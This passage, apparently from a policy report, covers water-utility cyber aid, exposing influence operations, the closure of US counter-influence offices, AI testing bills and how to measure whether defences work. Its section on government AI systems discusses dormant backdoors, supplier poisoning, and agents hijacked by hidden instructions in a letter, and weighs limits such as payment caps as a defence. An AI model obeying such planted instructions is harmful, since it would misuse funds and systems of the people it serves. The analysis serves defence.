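The institute concludes that utilities need people to help them apply the free material. The survey answers support this conclusion, though the institute has an interest in it because it provides coaches. New York gave wastewater operators a cheap incentive to take the course by counting it towards the training hours they need to renew their licences.

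Regulation is an alternative to voluntary help. The Biden administration's EPA tried to require security audits, but withdrew the rule after some Republican-led states challenged it in court. AWWA, the utilities' association, supports "sensible regulation" that allows for differences between systems, along with federal money for security.

### The aid programmes of 2026

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary help for utilities. On 31 August it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas in which about a dozen technology companies donate their services to test and strengthen utilities' defences. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised to "find out what works" and expand it. Other states and rural communities could follow, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches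 new program to secure water systems* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether utilities can maintain the protections after the pilot ends.

Other government help is smaller or more general:

- In 2025 EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with them on fixes. That is about 0.2% of the national total.
- A June 2026 executive order told agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, S&P Global reports. The Energy Department also funds a programme to assess public power utilities.
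- WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among utilities, is offering a free year's membership to eligible systems serving under 10,000 people.

AI companies have promised much larger sums, mostly as access to their own models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI had already offered free credits of up to $1 million, and other help, to states and utilities affected by the summer's attacks. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits for state and local governments, with up to $100,000 for smaller governments. Anthropic also has a separate $35 million credit fund for open-source software and infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

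The companies set the prices of their own models, so these totals don't show what the aid costs them or what it is worth to a utility. Credits also fit the problem poorly, because the main weakness in July was a controller wired to a modem. A model can review software and settings, but someone has to install a gateway on site. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, a security centre for state and local governments, looks more useful because it includes training and hands-on help. An assessor advising a small utility would probably rank a visit from an engineer above a large credit balance.

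### Exposing an influence operation

Exposing a campaign warns the public and helps platforms remove accounts, but it can also give the campaign an audience. X's announcement about Chinese accounts, for example, reached far more people than the posts it exposed.

Whether publicly exposing a false claim helps depends largely on how far the claim has already spread. In an invented example, suppose a claim convinces 5% of the people who see it, and a government warning about it reaches a million people. The warning changes the minds of a fifth of the readers who believed the claim, but leads one in a thousand of the readers who had not seen it before to believe it.

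| People who saw the claim | Believers before the warning | Won back | Newly convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 million | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

In the first case, officials should tell the platforms and the people targeted, and give researchers the technical details without a public announcement. In the second, they should warn the public. As a rough guide based on the Breakout Scale, officials can act quietly against most operations in Categories One and Two, and expose an operation publicly once the press or a well-known person repeats its claim. A warning can describe the fake accounts without repeating the story they spread.

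Exposure has some support at the higher end. According to *Trump Dismantled The Government Fight Against Foreign Influence* (2025), the research institute FDD credited American officials with blunting foreign influence before the 2024 election, partly by telling voters that Russia had made certain videos. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how the warnings changed what voters believed.

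### The American offices closed in 2025

The US government has since dismantled much of the system that produced such warnings. CBS News reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025. CISA put staff who countered foreign disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, whose funding Congress had let lapse. Later that year Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its functions elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* calls the center the last federal body dedicated to this work.

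By law, the government can't formally close the center until 2028, according to Just Security. Several intelligence offices now handle its duties, an arrangement the Brennan Center criticises as fragmented. The Justice Department can still prosecute related crimes such as espionage, and companies and universities continue to publish investigations.

Supporters of the closures say the offices threatened free speech. ASIS International reports that critics had accused the Global Engagement Center of censoring American conservatives, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the closure of its successor as a return to free-speech principles. In her order, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), Bondi cited "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "further weaponization".

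Opponents reply that the intelligence center never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. Lawfare notes that the FBI task force sometimes gave platforms information about foreign operations. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who traced the posts on X, said in iNFOnews' *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference creates opening* that only the FBI can do certain parts of the work.

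The free-speech concern is a good reason to stop officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. It is a weaker reason for the government to stop identifying who runs covert campaigns, because private researchers lack its intelligence and legal powers. A new office could publish its evidence and attributions, have no power to request removals, and report to both parties in Congress. Without one, the public relies more on companies such as OpenAI and X, which have their own interests in what they disclose.

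### Protecting government AI systems

| Defence | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment (starting with few users and harmless tasks) | How much goes wrong before staff notice | A backdoor that stays inactive during the early stages |
| Supplier checks | Hidden foreign models, weak security and poorly controlled training | Poisoning the supplier doesn't know about |
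| Limits on what an agent may do | The damage from a hijacked agent, whatever the cause | Harm within the permitted actions |
| Plans to work without the system | The cost of shutting it down | The attack itself |

The effectiveness of limits on what agents can do depends least on which model the attacker uses, because these limits don't require the agency to recognise the attack. An agent that can draft payments but not send them can't empty an account, even if it follows hidden instructions in a letter. The limit has to be in the payment software, because an attacker can try to override a written instruction to the agent.

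The invented benefits office shows how such limits can change whether testing is worthwhile. A hijacking would cost the office $100 million and has a 10% chance of happening in the first year. Two months of testing would cost $4 million and cut that chance to 3%, for a net gain of $3 million. Requiring a person to approve large payments would instead cap the damage at $10 million and cost $2.4 million a year in staff time. The expected loss would fall from $10 million to $1 million, for a net gain of $6.6 million. With the cap in place, the tests would prevent only another $0.7 million of expected loss, so they would no longer be worth $4 million. This assumes that staff read what they approve, which they may stop doing after a long run of correct payments.

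Supplier checks are most useful before an agency signs a contract, when it can still demand to know which model a product contains. A defence bill in December 2025 required American intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the AI models they use, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Agencies may need to work without an AI system for reasons unrelated to hacking. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (April 2026) described a serious dispute between the US government and Anthropic at a time when one of the company's models could have helped utilities. An agency that keeps its records in ordinary formats, and enough staff who know the old procedure, can keep working through a political dispute as well as an attack. It can also switch off a system it suspects without waiting for proof, so a rival's attempts to create doubt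 do less harm.

### Laws that would require testing

At least two bills before Congress would require outside checks on powerful AI models. One of them, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the testing. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

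Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill provides for independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden some state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would still override new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

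How well a testing requirement works depends on the testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on one plan for CAISI to test models, argues that the agency would need the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five leading developers.

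Britain already has an experienced government tester in AISI, which it set up in 2023 without a legal power to demand models. The institute has therefore relied on developers' cooperation. This can work well, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI defeated them, but a developer that expects a bad result could refuse. In the United States, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the government the power to demand models from the developers it covers.

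No such law would stop a hostile state from using a foreign open-weight model, though testers can download and examine one. For infrastructure, the main benefit of testing is therefore early warning. If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability several months after a closed model is found to have it, utilities have those months to prepare. Many of the utilities in the training pilot could not finish a six-week course on time, so a warning may achieve little without practical help.

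### Checking whether a defence worked

A low number of successful attacks in the year after a defence is introduced is weak evidence that it worked. With 40 attempts and a 3% success rate, there is a 30% chance of a year with no successes even if the defence has no effect. Attackers may also pause for unrelated reasons. An assessor should therefore measure what the defence was supposed to change, both before and after it is introduced.

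Tracking exposed controllers means counting them the same way each time. In April 2026 Censys found 3,891 Rockwell devices in the United States, according to VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed*. Censys's July figure was 24% lower. Forescout, using a different search engine, found 4,169 worldwide in June and 4,407 on 3 August, a rise of about 6%. Both trends could be right because the dates differ, but comparing one company's first count with the other's second would be meaningless. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes such disagreements to counting methods.

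Even a consistent count can mislead, because a controller that has only changed its internet address may seem to have disappeared. Censys therefore tracked the water control screens by a security certificate they shared. The July attackers also changed controllers' addresses, so some devices may have dropped out of the count because they had been hijacked.

The Texas pilot could provide much better evidence. If more utilities apply than it can help at once, the organisers could choose by lottery who goes first. After six months, they could compare exposed controllers in the two groups and have a red team attack a sample from each. A second check a year later would show whether the protections lasted after the free help ended. The number of credits spent or staff trained would not measure how well the protections work or how long they last.

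Other defences need their own measures of success. After a provider bans hackers, investigators should check whether the same hackers are using other models, because the number of closed accounts measures only the provider's activity. After exposing an influence operation, they should compare the change in its reach among real users with the change for similar operations that nobody exposed. An agency that has restricted what its AI agents can do should hire new testers to design new attacks, and record how much damage a hijacked agent can still do.
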